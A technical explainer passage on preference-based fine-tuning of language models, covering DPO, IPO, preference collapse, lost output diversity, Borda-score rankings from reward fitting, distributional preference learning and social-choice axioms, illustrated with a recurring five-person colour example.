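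Direct comparisons of DPO and PPO have had mixed results. Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as good as PPO on models with up to 6 billion parameters. Xiao and colleagues cite later papers that found DPO worse. Some of those papers attribute this to the limits of what the network can represent, and another emphasises the advantage of training on the model's own current answers.

### Unanimous labels and the IPO alternative

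All five people prefer red to green. If this is the only pair in the data, the DPO loss keeps falling as the policy moves towards red, and it reaches its lower limit only when green has zero probability. This is true whether the penalty weight τ is 0.1, 1 or 100. A larger τ slows the fall in green's probability, but the probability still goes to zero, so the penalty no longer limits how far the policy moves.

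The data can show unanimous agreement even when people disagree. If 80 per cent of people prefer one answer and developers ask three of them, all three will agree 52 per cent of the time. If developers ask only one person about each pair of answers, the data will show unanimous agreement on every pair.

RLHF has the same problem in principle, since the best-fitting reward gap is also infinite. But if fitting of the reward model stops early, the gap is finite and the penalty works as intended. With a gap of 5 and τ = 1, the policy chooses red at odds of 148 to 1, and a larger τ would reduce those odds. DPO has no separate second stage in which the penalty could act on a finite gap.

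Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, published in 2024, traced the difficulty to the way these methods convert preferences into rewards. They wrote down a general objective, in which i comes from the policy and j from the sampling distribution μ:

maximise the average of Ψ(P_ij) − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Ψ can be any function that never decreases. With Ψ(q) = log(q/(1 − q)) and Bradley-Terry choosers, this objective has the same optimum as RLHF and DPO. This Ψ goes to infinity as the win rate q approaches 1, so no finite penalty can balance it. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), which instead uses Ψ(q) = q, so Ψ never exceeds 1.

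In practice, IPO replaces the DPO loss with a squared error. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, prove that the IPO objective is equivalent to minimising the average of

( log(π_w / π_ref,w) − log(π_l / π_ref,l) − 1/(2τ) )².

Each pick pulls the log-ratio towards the finite target 1/(2τ), and the loss penalises overshooting the target as much as falling short. When people disagree, picks in opposite directions partly cancel, and for a single pair the log-ratio settles at (P_ij − 1/2)/τ. The table shows how often a model trained with each method gives the more popular of two answers when the reference model gives both the same probability.

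| Win rate of the popular answer | DPO, τ = 1 | IPO, τ = 1 | DPO, τ = 0.1 | IPO, τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 52.5% | 98.3% | 73.1% |
| 90% | 90% | 59.9% | over 99.9% | 98.2% |
| 100% | 100% | 62.2% | 100% | 99.3% |

IPO keeps some probability on the unpopular answer even when preferences are unanimous, and the amount depends on τ. The drawback is that it hardly distinguishes a large majority from a unanimous one. According to the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues showed in a small synthetic experiment that DPO can overfit where IPO does not.

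IPO does not solve the problem of responses that nobody compared. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO's loss controls the ratio between two answers' probabilities, not how far either probability has moved from the reference model. The policy that names green 90 per cent of the time would satisfy IPO's loss as easily as DPO's, provided its ratio of red to blue was right.

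### Preference collapse

Xiao and colleagues use the term preference collapse for the extreme case in which training makes a model virtually disregard minority preferences. They argue that a KL penalty can cause this even when the reward model is perfect, because the best policy multiplies the odds that come from human preferences by the reference model's odds.

Suppose the reference model names green 98 per cent of the time and red and blue 1 per cent each. A strong penalty (τ = 1) keeps this imbalance, so the best policy still names green 92 per cent of the time, although all five people prefer red to it. Weakening the penalty to τ = 0.1 removes nearly all the green but exaggerates the gaps between rewards, so the policy answers red 95.5 per cent of the time and blue, which three of the five like best, only 4.5 per cent. Xiao and colleagues show that replacing the KL divergence with another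 f-divergence does not remove the bias. Stopping training early reduces it, but the target of training remains biased.

To see how lopsided real reference models are, they used two open models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, to generate two responses to each of many prompts, and calculated how the reference model divided its probability between the two responses. The split was very often close to 0 and 100 per cent, whereas the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect that the length of the responses is responsible. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and a text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If every token has probability 0.8, a 50-token answer is about 70,000 times as probable as a 100-token one.

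That explanation also makes the finding less alarming, because a model can collapse between individual texts without necessarily collapsing between opinions. There are many more possible long answers than short ones, so each long answer can be very improbable while long answers as a group are common. If a model can recommend tea in one short sentence and coffee in a million long ones, we can't learn much about how often it recommends coffee by comparing the odds of two particular texts.

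### Matching the reward model's preferences

Xiao and colleagues then look for a penalty that would make the policy reproduce the reward model's preferences. Their target policy is π_i = exp(r_i) / Σ_j exp(r_j), the natural extension of the Bradley-Terry model to a choice among many responses. The penalty is a function R such that maximising Σ_i π_i (r_i + R(π_i)) gives this policy.

Since the probabilities must add up to 1, the condition for a maximum includes a constant λ that is the same for every response:

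r_i + R(π_i) + π_i R′(π_i) + λ = 0.

At the target policy, r_i equals log π_i plus a constant. Substituting this gives

R(π) + π R′(π) = −log π + constant.

The left-hand side is the derivative of π R(π). Integrating both sides and dividing by π gives

R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π.

The constants C₁ and C₂ do not affect which policy is best. C₁ adds the same amount to every policy's score, and C₂/π, weighted by π, adds C₂ for each response regardless of its probability. The remaining term is the average of −log π, or entropy, which is highest when all responses are equally likely. The standard KL penalty does not have this form because it also contains π_ref.

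With a finite list of responses, preference matching is the same as ordinary RLHF with τ = 1 and a uniform reference model. In the colour example it gives red 51 per cent, blue 38 per cent and green 11 per cent, regardless of the actual reference model. But 40 per cent of the five people put red first, 60 per cent put blue first and none put green first. The results differ because preference matching reproduces the preferences implied by the fitted reward model, which already misrepresents these people. If red and blue were the only colours, the fit would be exact and the policy would give red 40 per cent and blue 60 per cent. Adding green, which nobody puts first, makes the policy favour red over blue.

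Matching is also the wrong goal for many questions. Rafailov and colleagues point out that a model should not repeat a misconception in half its answers just because half of all people believe it. Xiao and colleagues accept this and ask for matching only where there is no single correct answer.

The method failed when applied directly to language models. OPT-1.3B's perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options for each next token, rose to 2,344, compared with about 7 under standard RLHF. This is probably because the entropy term rewards spreading probability over all texts, and almost all token sequences are gibberish. OPT's vocabulary of 50,272 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ sequences of 100 tokens. Xiao and colleagues therefore used a conditional version, which applies the entropy term only to responses that have a high enough probability under the reference model and the usual KL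 penalty to the rest.

They tested this version on a public dataset of 112,000 training examples and 12,500 test cases, using a fifth of the data to prepare the reference model and two-fifths each for the reward model and PPO. For each test prompt, they generated two responses and measured the KL divergence between how the policy and the reward model divided probability between them. The best conditional version reduced the average divergence from 2.23 to 1.57 (29 per cent) for Llama-2-7B, with a penalty weight of 1, and from 1.16 to 0.68 (41 per cent) for OPT-1.3B, with a weight of 0.1. They tried three weights on each model, and the best improvement at each weight ranged from 13 to 41 per cent.

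A method designed to reward entropy produced less of it than standard RLHF in every setting, for example 0.79 compared with 1.05 for the best Llama version. Its answers were also much longer, at 254 tokens compared with 108. The entropy figures seem to be averages per token, since a total of about 1 would mean that entire answers hardly varied. If so, the longer answers could still vary more as a whole. The experiment shows that text probabilities matched rewards more closely, but not that the models expressed a wider range of opinions.

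### How much variety do current models lose?

If training collapses a model towards a few answers, its responses to the same prompt should vary less. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) report the most detailed recent measurements of this in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* They used Olmo 3, an open model family with 7 billion parameters whose developers published a copy after each stage of training. Leading commercial developers do not release these intermediate copies, so outsiders cannot trace their models in the same way.

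Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 answers to each prompt across 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. They followed two versions of the model: Think, which reasons at length before answering, and Instruct, which answers directly. Both went through fine-tuning on example answers, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with rewards a program can mostly verify. The table gives the change in diversity at each stage, in percentage points of the original model's diversity.

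| Version | Example answers | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

Both versions lost about two-thirds of their variety, mostly before any preference training. Think had been trained on the outputs of only two other models, which left little variety for DPO to remove. Instruct had been trained on a broader mix, and DPO removed 37 per cent of its remaining variety. How much variety DPO removes therefore depends heavily on the model it starts from. The comparison is imperfect because Instruct began from the fine-tuned Think model and regained some variety before DPO.

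The same three researchers found a similar pattern in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026). They trained Llama-3.1-8B to summarise Reddit posts and then measured the semantic diversity of its news summaries. It was 0.46 after fine-tuning on examples, 0.21 after PPO and 0.24 after DPO, but 0.41 after KTO, another preference method. When the model had first been fine-tuned on news summaries, diversity was already down to 0.30, and it stayed at 0.30 or 0.31 after every preference method.

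The reinforcement learning stage for Olmo 3 had no KL penalty, yet the Think version became slightly more varied. This is consistent with the formula, because a verifiable reward gives every correct answer the same score. Many answers therefore tie for the highest score, and the optimum does not favour any one of them. A reward model trained on comparisons rarely produces exact ties. But even with verifiable rewards, this stage removed 37 per cent of the original diversity in the Instruct version's answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

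Some of the lost variety was mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct answers, less than 10 per cent of the narrowing remained on HumanEval, a programming test, so nearly all the variety lost there was in wrong answers. The share that remained was 57 to 64 per cent in mathematics and 83 per cent on a test of following formatting instructions. For code, *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) describes stronger counter-evidence from Shypula and colleagues (2025). They found that preference-tuned models varied less in wording and syntax but produced more programs that worked differently from one another, mainly because more of the programs were valid.

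The loss of diversity is harder to dismiss on questions of taste or value, where errors cannot explain it. In stories, both Olmo versions lost 63 per cent of their semantic diversity, although a model acting as judge preferred their stories to the original model's more than 97 per cent of the time. On prompts from PRISM, many of them on contested topics, the Think model lost 78 per cent. Its wording often became more varied while the content converged, so a casual reader could miss the change. Karouzos and colleagues caution that they can measure the narrowing but cannot identify which perspectives disappeared. The Think model still contradicted itself across answers to PRISM prompts, which could reflect several viewpoints or incoherence.

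Turning off Think's reasoning did not restore the variety, and Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes at the time of use cannot fix the loss on their own. More training might fix it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (September 2026) reports experiments in which additional fine-tuning corrected both models whose outputs were too uniform and models whose outputs were too varied.

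## Whose preferences prevail when people disagree?

Training favours the response with the highest reward, so when people disagree, the fitting of the reward model largely decides whose favourite wins. In the colour example, three of the five people prefer blue to either alternative, but the fit put red first. This happened because a single Bradley-Terry reward fitted to a mixed population ranks responses by their Borda score, as Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning*. A response's Borda score is its average win rate against the responses in the sample. It is named after the Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival a voter places lower.

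### Why one reward ranks by average win rate

Take a response k, and write Q_kj = σ(r_k − r_j) for the win rate over response j that the fitted rewards imply. Each pick of k over j pushes k's reward up with strength 1 − Q_kj, the slope of the log-likelihood. Each pick of j over k pushes it down with strength Q_kj. A share P_kj of the picks favour k and the rest favour j, so the net push from this pair is

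P_kj (1 − Q_kj) − (1 − P_kj) Q_kj = P_kj − Q_kj.

Response k meets j in proportion to μ_j. At the best fit, all the pushes on k's reward cancel out, so

Σ_j μ_j Q_kj = Σ_j μ_j P_kj.

The right-hand side is k's Borda score, computed from people's actual choices. The left-hand side is the average win rate that the fitted rewards imply. The fit therefore matches every response's average win rate exactly, even where it gets individual win rates wrong.

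The left-hand side is also the value at t = r_k of a single function,

f(t) = Σ_j μ_j σ(t − r_j).

Every term in f increases with t, so f does too, and f is the same function for every response. One response therefore has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

The argument requires a finite best fit and a reward model that can give each response any score. If the best fit would be infinite, developers can add a penalty on large rewards. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the ranking still follows the Borda score with this penalty when all responses are equally common in the sample. Chen and colleagues derive the same condition for DPO, so DPO raises the probabilities of responses relative to the reference model in the order of their Borda scores.

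In the colour example, red wins 40 per cent of its comparisons with blue and 100 per cent of those with green, an average of 70 per cent. Blue averages 60 per cent and green 20 per cent. (Counting each colour's comparison with itself as a half changes these averages but not their order.) The fit lowers red's win rate over green from 100 to 82.4 per cent. It must keep red's average at 70 per cent, so it raises red's win rate over blue by the same 17.6 points, from 40 to 57.6 per cent. In effect, red's victories over green count as evidence that red would beat blue, even though all five people have compared red with blue directly.

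Maura-Rivero and colleagues confirmed this with Gemma 2, an open language model with 2 billion parameters. After RLHF on comparisons from this population, the model named red almost every time. When they removed green from the comparisons and repeated the training, it named blue.

Real preference data are much sparser. In HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic, each conversation comes with only two candidate replies. If the reward model treated every conversation separately, the majority's choice would win in each one. But the model has to generalize, so it pools information from similar replies across many conversations, and replies to other prompts can then have the effect green had. The theorem gives the direction of this effect, but not the exact ranking when there are so few comparisons per prompt.

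### How green decides between red and blue

The Borda score depends on the sampling distribution as well as on people's preferences. Red's score is 0.5μ_R + 0.4μ_B + μ_G, and blue's is 0.6μ_R + 0.5μ_B + 0.6μ_G. Since the three shares add up to 1, the difference is

red's score − blue's score = 0.5μ_G − 0.1.

Red outranks blue exactly when green makes up more than 20 per cent of the sampled responses. The table shows the fitted result when red and blue share the rest of the sample equally. The last column assumes a reference model that outputs each colour a third of the time.

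| Green's share of the sample | Red's reward minus blue's | Implied win rate of red over blue | How often the best policy names red (τ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.21 | 44.8% | 11% |
| 20% | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 33.3% | 0.31 | 57.6% | 95.5% |
| 60% | 1.10 | 75.0% | over 99.9% |

Green affects the result because of where each person ranks it, even though nobody ranks it first and everyone's ranking stays the same from row to row. Ana and Bob rank green between red and blue. They pick red over green and green over blue, so every extra comparison with green separates red from blue in their picks. Carla, Dario and Eve rank green below both, so their comparisons with green don't separate red from blue. As more comparisons include green, Ana and Bob, who prefer red, gain influence over the choice between red and blue, and the other three, who prefer blue, lose it.

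The developers might not choose green's share deliberately. If they draw the responses from the model they are about to train, green's share is how often that model outputs green.

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. With equal sampling, red has 7 head-to-head wins among the five people, blue has 6 and green has 2. If Carla and Dario pretend to prefer green to red, red drops to 5 wins and blue comes first.

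### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term *hidden context* for anything that influences people's choices but is not part of the reward model's input. Examples include the annotator's identity, the instructions they followed, the wording of the question and a momentary lapse of attention.

Formally, the value of a response, u(i, z), depends on both the response i and the hidden context z. The win rate P_ij is the probability, over the possible contexts, that u(i, z) is greater than u(j, z), with ties counting as a half. The Borda result covers every kind of hidden context because the fit uses no information about people except the win rates.

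One example is a chatbot that helps American high school students apply to college. The company asks customers which answers they find more helpful, including answers that mention the Pell Grant, a federal aid programme for low-income students. Most customers come from high-income families and prefer other content. RLHF therefore teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less often, which helps most users slightly but seriously harms those who need the money to attend college.

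Suppose, for illustration, that 80 per cent of customers have high incomes and lose 1 unit of value by reading about the grant, while the other 20 per cent, who are low-income students, gain 20 units. Mentioning the grant is worth 3.2 units on average, but it wins only 20 per cent of comparisons, so its fitted reward is 1.39 lower than that of leaving it out. The fitted reward would be the same if the low-income students gained 20,000 units instead of 20.

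A more representative group of annotators might not solve the problem. If low-income students made up 40 per cent of the sample, the grant would still lose to the alternative. Giving the reward model the missing information would help more. If a student's message mentions family income, the reward model can learn that the grant is useful to that student and not to others.

### When the ranking matches average utility

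The Borda ranking is sometimes the same as the ranking by average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this happens when people's deviations from the average are equally random for every response. More precisely, each person's value for a response must equal its average value plus a deviation, and all the deviations must come independently from the same distribution. (They also need some chance of lying close together, which normal and uniform distributions both satisfy.)

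If response i has a higher average value than response j, it is at least as likely as j to beat any third response, because the deviations behave identically. It is also more likely than not to beat j. Its Borda score must therefore be higher.

The Pell Grant breaks this condition because people's values for it vary far more than their values for ordinary advice.

The method fails with the Pell Grant, where the majority prefers something with a lower average value. Siththaranjan and colleagues construct a case in which the majority always prefers the response with the higher average value and the fitted ranking is still wrong. The response names below are added for illustration.

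| Response | Value to people | Average value | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 10 to 60% of people, 0 to the rest | 6 | 0.57 |
| Safe | 3 to 90%, 1 to the rest | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| Dull | 2 to everyone | 2 | 0.33 |

The bold response beats each of the others 60 per cent of the time, and its average value is more than twice theirs. But the safe response beats the dull one 90 per cent of the time, enough to give it the highest reward. The win rates are almost the same as in the colour example, with bold as blue, safe as red and dull as green. Here the winner changes when the dull response makes up 25 per cent of the sample.

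Siththaranjan and colleagues also give a formula that shows how the Borda score treats strong preferences. The score replaces each person's value for a response with its percentile among that person's values for all the responses, then averages the percentiles across people. If a person's values are normally distributed, a response one standard deviation above their average is at the 84th percentile, a response at two is at the 98th, and a response at four is just short of the 100th. Moving from two standard deviations to four therefore adds very little to the score, even though the person may benefit much more from the second response.

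If 80 per cent of people place a response half a standard deviation below their average and the other 20 per cent place it four standard deviations above theirs, its average value is 0.4 standard deviations above the typical response. But its average percentile is about 45, which is below the middle.

In a simulation of the effect, each option was a number between 0 and 1. Options below 0.8 were worth their own number, while options from 0.8 upwards were worth either twice their number or nothing, with equal probability. The average value therefore rose steadily as the number increased from 0 to 1, but the Borda score fell from about 0.90 just below 0.8 to 0.45 just above it. The learned rewards closely followed the Borda score.

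Whether this treatment of strong preferences is a flaw depends on the case. It hurts low-income students who need to know about the grant, but it also limits the influence of people with extreme demands. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous.

The Borda count is also known for favouring compromises, and red is arguably one, since everybody ranks it first or second while two people rank blue last. Suppose Ana and Bob value red at 10 and blue at 0. If the other three value blue at 10 and red at 9, red has an average value of 9.4 and blue 6, so red is better. If those three value red at only 1, its average drops to 4.6 and blue is better. Each person's ranking is the same in both cases, so the fitted rewards are too. No method can recover average utility from comparisons alone in every such case.

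The Borda count can also pass over a good compromise. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, describe a model that cannot tell three user requests apart and so must handle them all with the same strategy. The requests act as the voters. Strategy A is best for two of them and worst for the third, B is best for the third and worst for the other two, and C is second-best for all three. A wins 4 pairwise comparisons, C wins 3 and B wins 2, so the Borda count ranks A first. But if the best strategy for each request is worth 10, the second-best 9 and the worst 0, C is worth 27 in total and A only 20.

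This kind of disagreement can arise with a single annotator whose judgments are perfectly consistent, because the hidden context is in the requests.

### Learning a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning (DPL), in which the reward model gives each response a probability distribution over scores instead of one number. In one version, the distribution is normal, with mean m_i and standard deviation s_i for response i. The predicted win rate is then

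P_ij = Φ( (m_i − m_j) / √(s_i² + s_j²) ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. In a second version, the model spreads each response's probability over ten evenly spaced scores. The spread represents differences in hidden context, so it need not disappear as the data grow.

The ten-score version can fit the colour example perfectly. For example, green could always score 2 and red always 3, while blue scores 4 with probability 0.6 and 1 with probability 0.4. Red then always beats green, and blue beats each of the others 60 per cent of the time, as in the data.

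The data still do not determine the average scores. Blue averages 2.8 here, slightly less than red. Raising blue's top score from 4 to 5 would increase its average to 3.4 without changing any win rate. DPL therefore shows that people disagree about blue, but not whether blue is better on average.

To measure disagreement across a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues use the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between the responses themselves:

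r² = Var(m) / (Var(m) + average of s²).

An r² of 1 means hidden context has no effect, and lower values mean it has more.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method in 2023 on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which people judged some pairs of replies for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. A reward model trained on both sets isn't given the standard used for each pair. In the original data, however, the prompt often indicated the standard, because most of the harmlessness prompts were attempts to provoke bad behaviour. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard, so that the prompt no longer indicated which one applied.

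With the normal version of DPL, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two combined. The ten-score version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. In both versions, the lower r² for the combined data revealed the conflict between the two standards, even though neither version had information about which standard applied to which pair. The r² values are only meaningful relative to others from the same version, since 0.53 is the result for the combined data in one version and for the harmlessness data alone in the other.

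They then tested the reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. Each prompt came with a safe response and an unsafe one, and they counted how often the reward model scored the unsafe response higher. In the cautious rows of the table, each response's score is the 1st percentile of its distribution instead of the average.

| Reward model | Training data | Prefers the unsafe response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
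|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Combined | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal DPL | Combined | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal DPL, cautious | Combined | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten-score DPL | Combined | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten-score DPL, cautious | Combined | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Distributional preference learning (DPL) made the reward model more likely to prefer unsafe responses when it ranked them by average score. When it instead ranked them cautiously, by the 1st percentile of each response's score distribution, it preferred the unsafe response in 13.4 per cent of cases, compared with 25.1 per cent without DPL. Its accuracy on helpfulness fell by two percentage points. An unsafe response that follows the user's instructions scores high for helpfulness and low for harmlessness, so its distribution is wide and its 1st percentile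 is low.

All the reward models were versions of Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023. GPT-3.5 agreed with the human labels only 63 per cent of the time when it judged by the same standard. The relabelling also made the conflict harder to detect from the prompt than it was in the original data. Siththaranjan and colleagues measured the reward models' scores but did not train a chatbot with them. The experiment is good evidence that DPL can detect a strong conflict between two standards, but the size of the safety improvement may be different in current systems.

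Cautious scoring also favours some people over others. In the colour example it would choose red, because blue has a 40 per cent chance of the lowest score. With a cut-off at the 1st percentile, a small group that strongly dislikes a response can come close to vetoing it. This near-veto is sensible for instructions on how to commit a crime, but much harder to defend for a favourite colour or a contested political question. Where developers know which standard each annotator used, they can train a separate reward model for each standard and decide openly how to combine the models.

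### Choosing which responses to compare

Developers can also change the result by choosing different responses to compare. Chen and colleagues analyse this for IPO, which does not assume the Bradley-Terry model. Its best policy is

π_i ∝ π_ref,i exp( Σ_j μ_j P_ij / τ ).

The sum in the exponent is the Borda score, so dropping the Bradley-Terry model doesn't change the ranking, but it does make the policy less extreme. With equal sampling, a uniform reference model and τ = 0.1, the IPO policy names red 65 per cent of the time, blue 33 per cent and green 2 per cent, while the RLHF policy names red 95.5 per cent of the time.

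Chen and colleagues prove that no sampling distribution fixed in advance works for every population. For any such distribution, they can construct a population in which one response beats every other by a majority, yet IPO gives a different response a higher probability. (They assume a uniform reference model, so that only the comparisons affect the ranking.)

A response that usually beats each of the others can still rank third out of four. Suppose the first response beats each of the others 51 per cent of the time, the second beats the third and fourth 99 per cent of the time, and the third beats the fourth 99 per cent of the time. If nearly all comparisons are against the fourth response, the second and third both score about 0.99 and the first scores only 0.51.

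Developers who can adapt the sampling to the population can always rank such a majority favourite first. When nearly all comparisons are against the favourite, its own score is close to one half and every other response scores lower. In the colour example, sampling mostly blue would do this, as would any distribution with less than 20 per cent green. When there is no single favourite, there is still a smallest group of responses whose members each beat every response outside it. Chen and colleagues prove that some sampling distribution ranks this group above all the rest.

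This is difficult because developers must already know roughly which responses people prefer. Chen and colleagues suggest estimating these preferences from earlier comparisons but leave the method to future work. They also note that people and well-trained models tend to produce better responses more often than uniform sampling would, which already brings the sampling closer to what is needed.

Even perfect knowledge of people's preferences may not be enough to get the whole ranking right. Chen and colleagues prove that for some populations with a clear majority order, no sampling distribution reproduces that order. The illustrative win rates below have this property. Each number is how often the row's response beats the column's.

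| | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 55% | 65% | 55% |
| Second | | 70% | 60% |
| Third | | | 54% |

The first response ranks above the second only if the top two make up more than half of the sample. The third ranks above the fourth only if the bottom two are at least 2.5 times as common as the top two, so developers cannot meet both conditions.

The problem disappears if majorities never shrink as responses get further apart in the ranking. In the colour example, at least as many people would have to prefer blue to green as prefer red to green, but the figures are three and five. A population that follows the Bradley-Terry model always meets this condition, so IPO produces the correct order under any sampling distribution.

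Even when the order of the answers stays the same, their probabilities can change a great deal with the sample. Suppose two good answers always beat the many weak ones, and people prefer the first good answer to the second 70 per cent of the time. Both do equally well against weak answers, so the gap between their Borda scores is 0.2 times the share of good answers in the sample. Take IPO with τ = 0.1 and a uniform reference model. If good answers make up 2 per cent of the sample, the trained model gives the first good answer 51 per cent of the probability the two share. If they make up 90 per cent, it gives the first 86 per cent.

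Chen and colleagues prove a general version of this result for populations with a small group of good responses and a long tail of poor ones. Sampling more of the higher-ranked responses always widens the gaps between the good ones. This helps the model distinguish good answers from slightly better ones, but it also concentrates the policy on fewer answers. The effect can build up when the model's outputs supply the next round of comparisons.

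If people follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, DPO's best policy is the same under every sampling distribution that includes all the responses. Chen and colleagues prove that this is the only case in which sampling makes no difference. If developers sampled almost nothing but responses i and j, DPO would have to match the win rate between those two. A policy that stayed the same whichever pair they chose would therefore have to match every win rate with one set of rewards, which is what the Bradley-Terry model assumes. For other populations, all that Chen and colleagues prove about concentration in DPO is that when the gaps between responses are already large, a small shift towards more even sampling reduces a weighted average of those gaps, though not necessarily each one.

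## Which principles of fair voting does the result respect?

Fitting one reward to people who disagree is in effect an election in which annotators vote and responses are the candidates. Social choice theorists, who study collective decisions mathematically, judge voting rules by axioms, which are simple requirements that a fair rule should arguably meet. In the colour example, the fitted reward meets one of the usual axioms and fails most of the others.

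### Arrow's theorem

Kenneth Arrow's 1951 impossibility theorem is about rules that combine people's rankings of three or more options into one group ranking. Arrow proved that if such a rule works for every possible set of rankings and meets two conditions, it must be a dictatorship, in which one person's ranking always becomes the group's. The first condition, unanimity, is that the rule puts A above B whenever everyone does. The second, independence of irrelevant alternatives, is that the rule's order of A and B depends only on how each person orders those two.

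A reward model also produces a single ranking, from the highest reward to the lowest. The theorem therefore applies to any method of fitting one to people's complete rankings, whatever loss function it uses. When each response can have any reward, Bradley-Terry fitting ranks responses by Borda score. This respects unanimity and has no dictator, so it must violate independence. The example shows this violation when Carla and Dario move green above red. Blue then replaces red at the top, even though nobody has changed their order of red and blue.

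(The Bradley-Terry assumption of the same name is about one person's choices. Arrow's condition is about the group's ranking.)

Position papers by Mishra (2023) and by Dai and Fleisig (2024) discussed judging RLHF by such axioms. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) point out in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that these papers offered no technical results. The theorem only partly applies to RLHF because it covers rankings, and a policy can divide its probability between red and blue. It also assumes that everyone has ranked every option, but a reward model must score responses that nobody has compared.

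### Five tests on three colours

The table applies five common axioms to the Bradley-Terry fit, with equal sampling and a free choice of reward for each colour.

| Axiom | Requirement | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity, or Pareto optimality | If everyone prefers one response to another, its reward is higher | Red is above green | Passes |
| Majority consistency | A response that more than half of people rank first has the highest reward | Blue is first | Fails |
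| Condorcet consistency | A response that beats every other by a majority has the highest reward | Blue is first | Fails |
| Pairwise majority consistency | If the majority verdicts form a ranking, the rewards follow it | The order is blue, red, green | Fails |
| Independence of clones | Adding a copy of a response leaves the rewards unchanged | Adding navy, a copy of blue, changes nothing | Fails |

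For the last test, suppose all five people value navy exactly as they value blue, and developers sample the four colours equally. Red's lead over blue falls from 0.31 to 0.11. A second copy of blue makes red and blue tie, and a third puts blue first, because each copy reduces green's share of the sample and red leads only while that share is above 20 per cent.

Under the classical version of this axiom, adding a copy of a candidate must not change the winner. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) applies a stricter version to reward learning, in which the whole reward function must stay the same. Exact copies are often easy to merge before training, but language models also produce many paraphrases. According to Halpern and colleagues, a weighted version of the Bradley-Terry loss solves the problem. It weights each response by the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to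 it than to any other candidate, so near-copies split one share.

If each colour covers a third of the space, blue and navy together count for a third, and red keeps its lead of about 0.31 no matter how many copies of blue there are. The fix makes the result stable but not majoritarian, and it depends on how developers measure the distance between two responses.

### When rewards must follow features

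The fit passes the unanimity test only because it can set each colour's reward independently. A real reward model calculates every reward from the same parameters, which lets it score new responses. Ge and colleagues study the simplest case, which they call linear social choice. Each response i has a list of known features x_i, and its reward is a weighted sum of them, r_i = θ · x_i. Fitting can change only the weights θ. In a language model, the features could be the inputs to its final scoring layer.

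This restriction rules out some rankings. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) gives the example of three responses on a line. A linear reward can only rise or fall along the line, so it can produce only two of the six possible rankings. If the three colours were equally spaced on a line, their order along it would decide the winner.

| Colour in the middle | Ranking from the Bradley-Terry fit |
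|---|---|
| Red | Blue, red, green |
| Blue | Red, blue, green |
| Green | Red, green, blue |

Each of the five people makes the same choices in every row. In the first row, the geometry happens to produce the majority's ranking. In the last row, green ranks above blue, even though three of the five prefer blue.

With two features, and three responses that do not lie on one line, every ranking of the responses is possible again. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, note that any finite best fit in this case respects unanimity. With more responses, the best fit can violate even unanimity.

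To prove this, Ge and colleagues place three responses a, b and c at (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). Most people rank them a, b, c, and the rest rank them in reverse. The best-fitting rewards put b halfway between a and c. Since c has a reward of zero, a's reward must be twice b's, so 2θ₁ + θ₂ = 2(θ₁ + θ₂). This gives θ₂ = 0, which means the fitted reward ignores the second feature.

They then add a near-copy of each response. The copy of c is slightly lower than c on the first feature and slightly higher on the second. Both groups prefer the copy, the minority because it dislikes the first feature and the majority because it cares a great deal about the second. But the fitted reward depends only on the first feature, so it ranks c higher. Any moderate weights would give c and its copy almost equal rewards, so this comparison has very little influence on the fit.

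Nasipuri and colleagues report that the published proof uses an incorrect weight vector, and that correcting it proves the theorem. In the published version, the majority weighs both features equally, which would make it prefer c to its copy. A large enough weight on the second feature prevents this.

Hollender and Kraiczy compare the situation to a limited budget. If everyone agreed, the fit could increase all the weights until even tiny differences between responses produced clear gaps in reward. When people disagree, the fit is penalized for large gaps, because some people will always prefer the response with the lower reward. The fit therefore puts its limited weight on the comparisons that are most common or involve the largest differences in features, and it can fail to reflect a unanimous preference between two similar responses.

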